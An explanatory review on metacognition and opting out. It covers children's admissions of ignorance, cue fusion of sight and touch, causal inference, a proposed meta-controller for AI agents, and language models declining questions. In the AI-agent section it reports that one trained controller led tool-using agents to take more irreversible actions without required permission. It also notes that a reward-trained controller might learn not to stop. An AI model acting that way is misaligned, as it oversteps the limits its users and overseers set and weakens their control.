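The question may confuse children because the experimenter who asks it already knows the answer. In *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) instead had it asked by a partner who relied on the child's advice to name a hidden animal and win a sticker. Three-year-olds admitted that they didn't know on 81% of trials when they could see only a blurred view of the animal, and on 2% when they could see it clearly.

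The blur might have reminded the children of their ignorance, so Meyer and colleagues replaced the blurry window with a solid wall. Three-year-olds still admitted ignorance on 63% of trials. Most who admitted it did so immediately, so they weren't just changing their answer because someone had asked twice.

Meyer and colleagues think that talking about what one knows may have developed mainly to help people cooperate. To test whether the partner mattered, they removed the partner and had the experimenter who had hidden the toy ask the question. Three-year-olds then admitted ignorance on 45% of trials, compared with 22% and 30% in two earlier studies by other researchers. The effect of having a partner was not statistically significant, so something else about the new task must also have helped. One side of the box showed the animal and another didn't, which may have made the difference between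 knowing and not knowing easier to understand.

Even at school age, children who ask for help do not always judge themselves less confident. Selmeczy, Kazemi and Ghetti (2023), in *Seeking versus receiving help*, let children of five, seven and nine ask for hints in a memory test and told them that the hints were usually but not always right (a quarter were wrong). The five-year-olds agreed most often with the hints they had asked for. Only the nine-year-olds were less confident of their answers after asking for a hint than on trials where no hint was available.

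## How people combine sight and touch, and how that bears on opting out

Two senses, such as sight and touch, rarely give exactly the same estimate of the same thing. Cue fusion means combining their estimates into one, with more weight on the more reliable sense. The combined estimate can make a person sure enough to act when either sense alone would have left them in doubt.

### Judging a ridge by sight and touch

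Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four adults to judge the height of a virtual raised ridge by sight, by touch or by both. People saw the ridge in a mirror as a three-dimensional pattern of dots, and felt it through two devices that pushed back against their thumb and index finger as a real ridge would if they gripped it. On each trial they were given two ridges, one after the other, for a second each, and picked the taller. They got no feedback on their answers.

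The experimenters made sight less reliable by randomly shifting the dots towards or away from the viewer. They used four levels of this noise, from no shifts to shifts spread over twice the distance the ridge stood out.

The researchers first measured each sense separately. Using touch alone, people needed a height difference of about 4.7 mm from a 55 mm ridge to pick the taller ridge 84% of the time. Using sight alone, they needed about 2.2 mm with no visual noise and 11 mm with the most noise.

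When people used both senses, one of the two ridges looked up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt. The other looked and felt the same height, and the experimenters looked for the height at which it seemed as tall as the first. Suppose a ridge that looked 58 mm high and felt 52 mm high seemed as tall as an ordinary ridge of 56.8 mm. The person's estimate was then 80% of the way from the felt height to the seen height, so sight had a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2.

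People relied mostly on sight when the picture was clear and mostly on touch when it was very noisy. The noise varied unpredictably from trial to trial, so they must have weighted the two senses within the second that each ridge lasted. Afterwards, none of them reported noticing that the ridges they saw and felt had different heights.

### The fusion rule

The best weights follow from a short calculation. Suppose that sight and touch each give an estimate that is right on average, and that their errors are independent. Call the variance of the errors (the average squared error) V for sight and T for touch. If sight gets weight w and touch gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate is

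w² × V + (1 − w)² × T

As w changes, the slope of this expression is 2wV − 2(1 − w)T. At the minimum the slope is zero, so wV = (1 − w)T, and therefore:

w = T / (V + T) = (1/V) / (1/V + 1/T)

Each sense's weight is thus proportional to 1 divided by its variance. Putting this w back into the first expression gives the variance of the fused estimate:

V × T / (V + T)

This is always smaller than either V or T, so even a poor second sense helps a little.

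Ernst and Banks used measurements of each sense alone to predict how people would judge with both. The rule gives sight a weight of about 0.82 with no visual noise and 0.15 with the most, and the measured weights fell with noise much as predicted. People could also detect smaller differences with both senses than with either alone, by about the predicted amount. This improvement matters because someone who relied on sight in 80% of trials and touch in the rest would show the same average weights as someone who combined the senses in every trial with a weight of 0.8 on sight, but their judgements would vary more.

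Combining sight and touch helps most when the two senses are equally reliable, where it cuts the typical error by 29%. It helps little when one sense is much better. With no visual noise, adding touch to sight should reduce the smallest difference people could reliably detect only from 2.2 mm to 2.0 mm.

The brain may not need to calculate variances to do this. Ernst and Banks suggest that some neurons respond to seen heights and others to felt heights, and that each neuron responds most to one height. A clear view produces a narrow peak of activity across the visual neurons, while a noisy view produces a broad one. If the brain multiplies the visual and touch patterns together, the result peaks closer to the narrower of the two peaks, consistent with the rule.

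### From an opt-out to a commitment

Suppose a person's typical error (the square root of the variance) in comparing two ridges is 3 mm by sight and 4 mm by touch. The variances are 9 and 16, so sight gets a weight of 16/25, or 0.64, and touch gets 0.36. The fused variance is 144/25, or 5.76, so the typical fused error is 2.4 mm.

Now suppose sight and touch each indicate that the second ridge is 2 mm taller than the first. If errors follow a bell curve and either ridge was equally likely to be taller, confidence that the second is taller is about 0.75 from sight alone, 0.69 from touch alone and 0.80 from both. Suppose also that the person can opt out for a sure reward worth 78% of the reward for a correct answer, and that wrong answers carry no penalty. They should then answer only if their confidence is above 0.78, which requires both senses in this case.

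Dupoux and colleagues pair opting out with fusion, which changes what a person believes about the ridges. Opting out instead changes whether the person acts on that belief. They also use different information about uncertainty. The weights in fusion depend only on the relative size of the two senses' errors, so errors of 30 mm and 40 mm would give the same weights as errors of 3 mm and 4 mm. But with the larger errors, a reported difference of 2 mm would justify a confidence of only 0.53. A person could therefore weight their senses perfectly without being able to tell when to opt out.

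The fusion rule also doesn't add any uncertainty when sight and touch disagree. Suppose the second ridge looks 6 mm taller but feels 6 mm shorter. The fused estimate is 0.64 × 6 − 0.36 × 6, or +1.68 mm, and confidence that the second ridge is taller is 0.76. Confidence would be the same if the ridge both looked and felt 1.68 mm taller, because the fused variance depends on how reliable the senses are, not on their estimates. If the conflict grows to 7 mm each way, confidence rises to 0.79, and the person answers instead of opting out.

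That is a strange result, because two senses with these errors would disagree by 12 mm or more about the same pair of ridges less than 2% of the time. Such a large conflict suggests that one sense is faulty, or that the hand is touching something other than what the eyes see. Ernst and Banks's experiment didn't test conflicts this large, since the heights people saw and felt never differed by more than 11%. Ernst and Banks expected that with larger conflicts people might start to discount one of the senses.

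### Working out whether the signals share a source

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, proposed that the brain also estimates how likely it is that two signals come from the same source, and fuses them only to that extent. If there is one source, any gap between the signals must come from errors in the senses, so a large gap is unlikely. If there are two, a large gap is unremarkable. By Bayes' rule,

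chance of one source = p × L₁ / [p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₂]

where p is the chance of one source before considering the signals, and L₁ and L₂ are how probable these signals would be with one source and with two. The final estimate is an average of the fused estimate and the estimate from the relevant sense alone, weighted by the chances of one source and two.

Körding and colleagues tested this with sight and hearing. Nineteen people saw a brief flash and heard a burst of noise at the same moment, each at one of five positions across 20 degrees, and reported where each had been. The flash shifted the apparent position of the sound towards it, but by a smaller share of the gap when the two were farther apart. In the best fit, the typical error was about 2 degrees for sight and 9 degrees for hearing, so people who always fused the two would have placed the sound about 95% of the way to the flash,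 however large the gap. The causal model explained 97% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 56% for a model that always fuses. People behaved as if they started out assuming a 28% chance that the flash and the noise had a common source.

The model also explains an odd result from an earlier experiment, in which people reported whether a light and a sound had one cause. When they decided that there were two, they tended to place the sound too far from the light. According to the model, this is a selection effect. Errors in hearing sometimes make a sound seem farther from the light than it is, and people are most likely to conclude that there are two causes when this happens.

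In Roach, Heron and McGraw's *Resolving multisensory conflict* (2006), people judging the rate of sounds or flashes also shifted gradually from partly combining the two to keeping them separate. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026), a review, concludes that other primates make this kind of inference too. Brain scans in Rohe and Noppeney's *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (2015) suggest that the human brain keeps several versions of its estimate of location. Early visual and auditory areas represented locations as if the signals were separate, and a later parietal area did so as if the signals were fused. Only an area further along represented the mixture that the causal model predicts.

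To see how the model affects opting out with the ridges, suppose that one source and two sources are equally likely beforehand, that true height differences have a standard deviation of 20 mm, and that the person is asked whether the second ridge they *feel* is taller than the first.

| Sight reports | Touch reports | Chance of one source | Confidence if always fusing | Confidence with causal inference |
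|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 mm | +2 mm | 80% | 0.80 (taller) | 0.77 (taller) |
| +4 mm | −4 mm | 54% | 0.68 (taller) | 0.56 (shorter) |
| +6 mm | −6 mm | 20% | 0.76 (taller) | 0.79 (shorter) |

With a threshold of 0.78, someone who always fuses the two signals commits only when the senses agree. Someone who allows for two sources falls just short of the threshold even then, because what they see may come from a different source. At 4 mm each way, this second person can't tell whether to fuse the signals or separate them, so their confidence is close to 50% and they should clearly decline. At 6 mm each way, sight is probably irrelevant, so they can rely mostly on touch and commit to the opposite of the answer they would lean towards if they fused the signals.

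A conflict between the senses is therefore not always a reason to opt out. In this example, a moderate conflict lowers confidence more than a large one does. This would change if the person suspected that one sense was faulty but didn't know which, because a large conflict would then leave two opposite answers about equally believable.

### Confidence when several senses contribute

These calculations show how confident people should be, but few experiments have measured how confident they are. In *Metacognition in Multisensory Perception*, Deroy, Spence and Noppeney (2016) point out that a person might be unsure of the final estimate, of what each sense reported, or of whether the signals share a source. They ask whether people can monitor all three kinds of uncertainty.

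Early evidence suggests that confidence in the final estimate follows the fusion rule. In a pilot experiment reported in *Self-motion perception and sequential decision-making* (Jerjian, Harsch and Fetsch, 2023), five people sat on a moving platform in front of a screen of moving dots. They used a single eye movement to report both whether they were heading left or right of straight ahead and how confident they were. On some trials, the headings indicated by the dots and the platform differed by 3 degrees. People's choices shifted towards the more reliable cue, and their confidence ratings shifted in much the same way.

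The disagreement had no obvious effect on their overall confidence. The fusion rule predicts this, but the result is weak evidence for the rule, because people could not easily notice a 3-degree conflict and the causal model would also predict little effect from one so small.

Conflicts between the senses are larger in speech. If a video shows someone mouthing "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", many people hear "da" or "ga", which is called the McGurk illusion. Deroy and colleagues describe a study by White and colleagues in which people were less confident about these illusory syllables than about syllables they heard when sound and lips matched. This could mean they had some sense of the conflict.

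A later experiment found less evidence of this. Meijer and Noppeney (2023), in *Metacognition in the audiovisual McGurk illusion*, asked 14 people which consonant they heard, whether the sound and video came from the same recording, and how confident they were of each answer. People were more accurate and more confident when sound and lips matched than when they had only one of the two. But when they heard an illusory "g" or "k" and thought the sound and video came from the same recording, they were about as confident as when they heard a real one, so an opt-out would not have protected them from the illusion.

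Sight and touch may be easier to keep apart than two visual cues. In an experiment by Hillis and colleagues, which Deroy and colleagues also describe, people looked for the odd one out among three objects. The odd one had conflicting cues that would average out to match the other two. When two visual cues to the slant of a surface conflicted, people missed small conflicts. When seen and felt size conflicted, they could pick out the odd object, so fusion had not erased the separate information from each sense. Ernst and Banks's participants noticed no conflict, but they were comparing heights and had no reason to look for one.

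Both fusion and opting out can also go wrong if people misjudge how reliable a sense is. In *Automatic multisensory integration follows subjective confidence rather than objective performance*, Gao, Xue and colleagues (2025) showed 99 people two kinds of moving dots. In the first, half of the dots moved in one direction and many others moved in the opposite direction. In the second, a quarter of the dots moved in one direction and few or none moved in the opposite direction. People were less accurate with the first kind but more confident. They then judged the direction of a moving sound while trying to ignore the dots. The first kind influenced their answers more despite being less reliable, with an average weight of 0.29 against 0.20 for the second.

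If a person judging the ridges makes such a mistake, treating sight as having an error of 3 mm when it is really 6 mm, they will still give sight a weight of 0.64. The fused estimate then has an error of about 4.1 mm, slightly worse than touch alone, though the person believes the error is 2.4 mm. If sight and touch both indicate a difference of 2 mm, the person will be 80% sure when the evidence justifies only 73%, and will commit when they should decline.

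Gao and colleagues' title suggests that the brain uses its confidence to set the weights, but their model doesn't require this. In the model, busy displays produce more extreme signals, and the brain adds these to the sound without correcting for how variable they are. The extreme signals raise confidence and also shift the judgement of the sound more. Similarly, electrical stimulation in Fetsch and colleagues' experiment made monkeys more willing to commit to choices based on false evidence.

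Jerjian and colleagues note that the formula for fused variance assumes people gather evidence for the same length of time whether they use one sense or two. In *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task*, people who could answer whenever they liked were not always as precise with two cues as the formula predicts, because they also used the second cue to answer sooner. Since people tend to be more confident in quick decisions, a second sense might make them less likely to opt out even when it doesn't make them more accurate.

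Monkeys combine cues in a similar way. *The Neural Mechanisms of Visual and Vestibular Interaction in Self-Motion Perception* (2025) describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which macaques judged their heading more precisely from sight and body motion together than from either alone. The improvement was about as large as the rule predicts. In *Dynamics of visual, vestibular, and decision signals in multisensory cortical areas* (2026), Chiang, Haile and Fetsch added a bet to this task, so that monkeys reported their heading with one eye movement and bet on that answer with a second.

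Chiang and colleagues recorded from two brain areas, where signals that predicted the choice and the bet appeared only in the last few hundred milliseconds before the first eye movement. Confidence had therefore begun to form before the monkeys finished choosing, as it did in Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's experiment with moving dots. Their conference abstract does not report whether the monkeys bet more when they had both cues, a comparison that would show more directly whether combining cues changes a monkey's willingness to commit.

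### Children who rely on one sense

In *Young Children Do Not Integrate Visual and Haptic Form Information*, Gori, Del Viva and colleagues (2008) gave children aged 5 to 10 a version of the ridge task with real blocks. The children used sight, touch or both to judge which of two blocks was taller. On some trials, the block they saw was 6 mm taller or shorter than the one they felt.

Five-year-olds judging blocks relied mostly on touch, although their sight was about twice as precise. Their judgements with both senses were no better than with touch alone, so they would have done better using only sight. In a second task, judging the tilt of an object, children of the same age relied almost entirely on sight, even though the two senses were about equally precise. Between the ages of 8 and 10, children began to weight the senses by their reliability, as adults do.

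Other studies give different ages. *The influence of intersensory discrepancy on visuo-haptic integration* (2014) reports that a conflict between sight and touch affected six-year-olds much as it affected adults. *Visuo-haptic processing of unfamiliar shapes* (2023) cites work that puts the change at 8 or 9, and other work in which children mostly relied on a single visual cue until they were 12. The age evidently depends on the task. Gori and colleagues point out that infants of 8 to 10 months already turn faster towards something they can both see and hear than towards something they can only see or only hear.

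Balcomb and Gerken's three-year-olds could opt out selectively, skipping questions they were less likely to get right, but the children in Gori and colleagues' study didn't combine sight and touch as adults do until about age eight. This suggests that the two abilities can develop separately. The comparison is rough, because one study tested memory and the other perception, and Gori and colleagues didn't measure confidence. Offering children an opt-out in Gori and colleagues' block task would show whether five-year-olds decline when touch is unreliable, even if they fail to use sight.

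Gori and colleagues suggest that young children keep sight and touch separate so that one can be used to correct the other. As a child's fingers lengthen and eyes grow, the same block produces different signals, so each sense needs regular correction. Fusing the senses would remove the difference between the two signals, which the child needs to make that correction.

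## A proposed controller that stops an AI agent when it is unsure

In their March 2026 paper, Dupoux and colleagues propose an AI agent in which one controller would handle both cue fusion and opting out. They object that today's AI models learn almost nothing once they are in use. Engineers choose the training data, decide when each kind of training starts and stops, and build a new model when the old one no longer fits the world. The proposed agent would make these decisions itself.

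### Systems A, B and M

System A learns by observing. It finds patterns in what it senses and learns to predict what comes next, as infants do when they become attuned to the sounds of their native language between 6 and 12 months. It can learn from huge amounts of data, but it can't choose what to observe and has trouble telling causes from correlations.

System B learns by trying actions and adjusting them to reach a goal, as a child does when learning to walk. In AI this is mostly reinforcement learning, which can need an enormous number of attempts. System B can use System A's predictions to plan, and its actions can provide better data for System A.

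System M is a meta-controller, a component that reads internal signals and switches the other parts on, off or between modes. It doesn't handle images or movements itself. Dupoux and colleagues write it as a policy:

π(aᵐ | sᵐ)

Here sᵐ is the meta-state, which summarizes the agent's internal condition; aᵐ is a meta-action; and π gives the probability of each meta-action in each meta-state. The meta-state includes signals about knowledge, such as confidence and prediction error, and bodily signals, such as pain or low energy. It also includes alarms for things that mattered in evolution, such as heights or a looming object. A meta-action might connect System A to memory instead of the senses, turn on learning in System B, or give either system a new goal. In sleep, for example, System M would shut off the senses and muscles while Systems A and B learned from replayed memories.

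Unlike System B's policy, System M's core policy does not change with experience. It is a fixed table that "dictates when to explore, when to plan, and when to act". A search that imitates evolution would find this table by running many simulated lives, scoring each one and adjusting what the next agents start with. Dupoux and colleagues have not built the agent. They call their proposal a blueprint and think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away.

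### The table entry on uncertainty

An appendix lists internal states that affect attention, learning or behaviour in people and animals. Its entry for uncertainty covers human infants and primates and lists two effects. The first is cue fusion, which is classed under learning and cites Ernst and Banks's experiment. The second is halting exploitation by opting out, which cites Goupil and colleagues' study of infants and Hampton's study of monkeys.

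The first effect doesn't match the study cited for it. Ernst and Banks tested adults and measured perception rather than learning. The paper's main text describes the same experiment as a case of selecting input, which fits better. It also isn't safe to extend the result to infants, because the children in Gori and colleagues' study did not weight sight and touch by their reliability until about age eight.

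The fusion rule can also describe learning if an agent combines an old estimate with a new observation, instead of sight with touch. If the old estimate has a variance of 4 and the observation a variance of 12, the rule gives the observation a weight of 4/16, so the agent moves a quarter of the way towards it. If the old estimate also has a variance of 12, the agent moves half of the way. The agent therefore learns faster when it is less sure of what it already believes. This may be what the table means, but Ernst and Banks didn't test it.

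The second effect has better support, because both the infants and the monkeys opted out more when their memories were likely to be weak. But neither study shows a change in how the subject learns, which is System M's main function. A monkey that declined a test learned nothing more about the picture, and an infant who asked for help saw where the toy was, but that didn't help on the next trial.

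### One cycle of such an agent

Suppose a household robot is about to pour white crystals from a jar into a cake mix, and is 70% sure that they are sugar, not salt. Pouring sugar is worth 1, pouring salt is worth −4, and leaving the cake unmade is worth 0. By the payoff rule, the threshold for pouring is 4/5, or 80%. The robot and its numbers are an illustration. The last column of the table shows how much of the cycle comes from Dupoux and colleagues.

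| Step | Illustration | What the paper specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate uncertainty | The robot puts the chance of sugar at 70% | System M reads uncertainty, but the paper gives no method for measuring it |
| Compare it with a threshold | 70% is below 80% | A fixed table links internal states to actions, with no stated threshold |
| Suspend the current policy | The robot doesn't pour | System M can disconnect System B, and uncertainty halts exploitation |
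| Choose what to do next | The robot looks, plans, asks or stops | Exploring, planning and seeking help are possible responses, with no rule for choosing among them |

The last step needs more than a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the owner knows what is in the jar, but interrupting her carries a penalty of 0.2. Asking is then worth 0.7 − 0.2, or 0.5, because the robot will pour only if she says it is sugar. Reading a faded label carries a penalty of 0.05 and reveals the contents half the time. The best policy is to read the label and ask only if it is illegible, which is worth 0.55. If nobody is home, the robot should read the label and stop if it can't make it out. Planning won't help, because thinking harder won't reveal what is in the jar. The robot starts out 70% sure in both cases, so System M would also have to take into account each option's penalty and what it might reveal.

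In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to make a similar choice for language-model agents that use software tools. The controller could have the agent ask the user, search for information, or take a reversible or irreversible action. To train it, they copied the agent's situation at 1,036 decision points, tried each permitted option in a separate copy and recorded the results.

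When the controller could intervene throughout a task, it did so at 93% of decision points, and the agent's benchmark score fell by 0.07. One likely reason is that the training data showed the effect of a single intervention, after which the agent carried on alone. The score rose by 0.03 when the controller handed back control after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row. However, this version took more irreversible actions without the required permission than the unaided agent did in every evaluation that reported them. Liu and colleagues also could not establish that this version did better than intervening about as often on a fixed schedule, so choosing the right moments may have contributed little to the gain.

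### Signals from systems that are still learning

System M can only be as good as the signals it receives. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that it needs well-calibrated estimates of uncertainty from Systems A and B, which have learned very little at the start. Estimates are well calibrated when the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. If the robot's stated confidence is 90% in cases where it is right 70% of the time, it will pour and lose 0.5 on average.

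An uncalibrated signal can be good enough for an animal facing one fixed set of payoffs, but System M would have to handle many kinds of decision. If the robot opens a cupboard to look for sugar and a wrong guess loses only 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. To use the same signal for cupboards and jars, the robot has to know which signal levels correspond to a 9% and an 80% chance of being right.

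Too little confidence can be harder to correct than too much, because an agent that acts finds out if it was wrong, while one that declines may never learn that it would have been right. Experimenters get this missing information about monkeys from forced trials, in which the monkey can't opt out. An agent could get it by sometimes acting despite its doubts when a mistake would do little harm.

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) show that a controller can adapt to a system that is still learning. Their controller chooses between fast reactions from a group of four neural networks and slower planning, based on a score that is high when the networks disagree or are uncertain. In three tasks, the networks kept learning from the planner's examples. As their uncertainty fell, the controller used them more and eventually stopped using the planner.

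The uncertainty score mattered most in a box-pushing puzzle, the only task in which a mistake could be impossible to undo. Without the score, the average time to finish, including planning, rose from 24 units to 74. But this controller had an easier job than System M would, because its planner had a perfect model of the world. A young agent would have to decide whether to trust a planner that was also still learning.

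With language models, getting a usable confidence signal is also a problem. According to *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), a controller that decides when a model should stop working on a problem depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The main test used the model whose confidence did this best, and the controller may be less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

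### Exploring or stopping

Uncertainty is also a common reason to act. Dupoux and colleagues say that System A's uncertainty can serve as an internal reward that makes System B explore until it is confident. This is consistent with "halts exploitation" if the agent stops collecting reward in order to learn more, but conflicts with it if the agent can learn more only by doing something dangerous.

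Suppose a familiar action earns 0.8 on average, while an agent expects an unfamiliar one to earn 0.6, give or take 0.3. An agent that adds the uncertainty as a bonus values the unfamiliar action at 0.9 and tries it, while a cautious agent that subtracts it arrives at 0.3 and avoids the action. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) trains a system to run an electricity network using an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the system's estimates improve. An agent in *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) explores puzzle games while its uncertainty is above a threshold and commits once it falls below.

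The bonus makes sense if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, points out that being optimistic about the unknown means assuming that later gains can make up for early losses. Opening the wrong cupboard does little harm, and the robot learns that the sugar isn't there. When an error would be irreparable, Plaut recommends that the agent not act until it has enough evidence.

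When an action is irreversible, waiting can be right even if confidence is above the ordinary threshold. If the robot is 90% sure that the jar contains sugar, pouring is worth 0.5, which is better than giving up, but asking the owner is worth 0.7. The option to ask raises the threshold for pouring from 80% to 95%. *Metis AI* (2026) explains that Arrow and Fisher described this general effect in 1974. When a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the freedom to choose differently as new information arrives has value.

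A cautious agent can also keep missing a better option because it never explores. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes an agent that can take a safe reward at every step or give up one reward to find out whether something better exists. Suppose the safe reward is 0.3 and there are 100 steps. Playing safe earns 30. Exploring earns 29.7 if there is nothing better, and 98 if there is a way to earn 1 per step that takes one more step without reward to reach. An agent that plans for the case where nothing better exists compares 29.7 with 30 and plays safe. Because it learns nothing from this, it makes the same choice at every later step. Even if the chance of something better is only 10%, exploring would earn 36.5 on average.

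The source of the uncertainty also matters. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves that agents should explore more when rewards change over time, and less when outcomes are noisy. For example, an agent should recheck a cupboard if people keep moving its contents, but it learns nothing useful from flipping a fair coin again. Many standard methods treat these two kinds of uncertainty the same way.

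A controller that measured only the amount of uncertainty therefore couldn't determine whether an agent should explore or stop. System M's inborn alarms could supply part of the missing information. Its table could direct an agent to explore when it is unsure about a toy and to stop when it is unsure near a drop. Software agents would need different alarms, for the irreversible actions that *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists, such as deleting records, sending messages and making payments.

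### Whether the rule should be fixed

In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) objects that an agent with a fixed System M can't revise its own criteria for switching, and so falls short of the autonomy that Dupoux and colleagues want. Dupoux and colleagues had already argued that a fixed controller can still support new ways of learning, such as learning from instruction. A fixed rule can also produce different behaviour as its inputs change, since an agent that becomes more confident will stop less often. But if mistakes become more serious during the agent's life, its confidence threshold should rise, and a table that doesn't include the stakes as an input can't raise it.

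*Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) argues that AI systems should learn this kind of control, and *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) describes a controller that learns from the reward each meta-action brings. But a controller that gets more reward for finishing tasks may learn not to stop. A fixed rule would be easier for people to inspect, which matters because Dupoux and colleagues suggest that people should be able to audit and constrain System M.

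Two later projects claim to be partial versions of the design. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes a monitoring component for software agents as a concrete System M. *TFGN* (2026) reports the first version of Systems A and M at the scale of a language model, but withholds the details of how it works.

To judge such systems, researchers need to test whether the switching depends on the agent's internal state. Dupoux and colleagues propose comparing how quickly agents and people learn a new video game or a language. Kalaitzidis points out that an agent could also do well if its engineers had arranged its switching in advance. He suggests comparing the agent with one whose switching someone else controls. If the two behave differently, he would take that as evidence that the agent's switching is its own.

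A difference in behavior is weak evidence that the agent's switches track its uncertainty, because switching at random would also change its behavior. A stricter test would run the agent once with its own switches and once with the same number of switches at times copied from another run. If it did equally well both times, its own switches matched its uncertainty no better than random ones would, as with a monkey that opted out at random.

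## Language models that may decline a question

Language models produce a signal that a controller like System M could use. Before writing a word, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. On a multiple-choice question, these probabilities show how strongly the model favours each option. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) adapted methods from animal experiments to test whether confidence measured this way affects a model's decision to decline a question.

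They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The experiment had four phases:

1. The model answered every question with no way to decline, and the researchers recorded its confidence in each answer.
2. It got the same questions with a fifth option, "5", for declining.
3. The researchers raised or lowered confidence inside one of the models and counted how often it declined.
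4. They told the model to decline whenever its confidence was below a given threshold.

The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all of them older. They were told to answer with a single number and no explanation.

### The same questions with and without an opt-out

Raw output probabilities tend to be too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues corrected them by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant. They chose the constant using another 1,000 questions, so that confidence matched accuracy. For GPT-4o it was 4.1. If one of two options leads by 4 in raw score, this correction lowers its probability from 98% to 73%.

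The models had no memory of the first phase during the second, so each question could appear in both a forced trial and a chosen trial. In the table of results, the implied threshold is the confidence at which a curve fitted to the model's choices predicts a 50% chance of declining.

| Model | Accuracy with no opt-out | Questions declined | Accuracy on questions answered | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
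| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% |

The accuracies on answered questions are calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong answers. For Gemma and Qwen, Kumaran and colleagues also give figures two or three points higher, which don't match those shares. GPT-4o's threshold is uncertain too, because the coefficients they report for a curve based on confidence alone give a value of 56%.

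All four models were more accurate when they could decline, but the gains were small given how many questions they declined. Assuming the option to decline didn't change GPT-4o's answers to the other questions, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined, compared with 69% of those it answered.

Confidence from the first phase predicted which questions the models would decline. When GPT-4o's confidence was ten points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to decline. This effect was roughly ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. But confidence left much of the behaviour unexplained, with a fit of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

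Kumaran and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs. For the other three models, this is public rather than private information in Hampton's sense, because an outsider could know it. Each model's own confidence still improved predictions of whether it would decline, so these models were not just declining questions that are hard for language models in general.

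It is less clear that choosing "5" meant "I'm unsure". The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, an instruction to choose "5" if the model saw no clearly correct answer, and the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". Every question had a correct option, but a model could have chosen "5" as a fifth answer meaning "none of these", much as the capuchins used their "middle" response.

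*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up study, largely removes this problem. The model first answered a question, and only then learned that it could either show its answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". When Kumaran removed the words urging caution from the prompt, models declined less often, but they still declined more of their wrong answers than their right ones. The prompt therefore accounts for some of the high rates of declining in the first study, but the tendency to decline wrong answers more often does not depend on it.

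The first study also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4% of the questions. As with the capuchins, a model that rarely declines may simply have a low threshold. But leaving it out limits the results to models that were already willing to decline. Kumaran and colleagues' finding that confidence predicted declining "in every case" therefore covers four of the five models they tried.

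### Changing confidence inside the model

Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering to test whether a model's confidence affects its decision to decline a question. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, and activation steering changes these numbers while the model works. The researchers chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They averaged the numbers over each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. Adding this difference to Gemma's numbers on new questions should raise its confidence, and subtracting the difference should lower it.

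Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. On the questions it answered, Gemma was only slightly more accurate with the low-confidence steering (59%) than with the high-confidence steering (54%).

The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of steering's effect passed through each of two possible intermediate steps. The first was a shift of probability from "5" to the four answers, which they treated as a change in confidence. The second was a change in how readily Gemma declined at a given level of confidence. They attributed 67% of the effect to the first and 26% to the second, and concluded that steering worked mainly by changing confidence.

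A weakness of this analysis is that its measure of confidence is nearly the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain. Gemma gives the most probable response, so it declines exactly when "5" is more probable than its best answer. The analysis measured confidence as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of "5".

Suppose Gemma gives its best answer a probability of 0.37 and "5" a probability of 0.25, the averages without steering. If something raises "5" to 0.40 and shrinks the four answers in proportion, the best answer falls to about 0.30 and Gemma declines. The analysis would count this as a loss of confidence, even though the ratios between the four answers' probabilities haven't changed.

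The steering has a similar problem. The researchers picked the two groups of questions by how far the best answer was ahead of "5", and about 30% of the difference between the groups came from the probability of "5". Adding the resulting vector may therefore have changed Gemma's tendency to choose "5" as well as its confidence in the answers. Fetsch and colleagues' stimulation of monkeys' visual neurons avoids this problem because it also shifted which direction the monkeys chose.

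Kumaran ran a better test in the follow-up study, taking the steering direction from the internal state of a newer model, Gemma 4, just after it had answered and before the prompt mentioned declining. Adding this direction still changed how often the model later declined. An inclination to choose "5" can't explain this result, so there is now fairly strong evidence that some internal state related to confidence causes declining. Whether that state should be called confidence depends on how well it predicts whether the model's answers are correct.

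### Thresholds set by instruction

In the fourth phase, each model was told to decline if its confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still helped to predict which questions they would decline. For GPT-4o, the threshold and its own confidence had about equally large effects on whether it declined.

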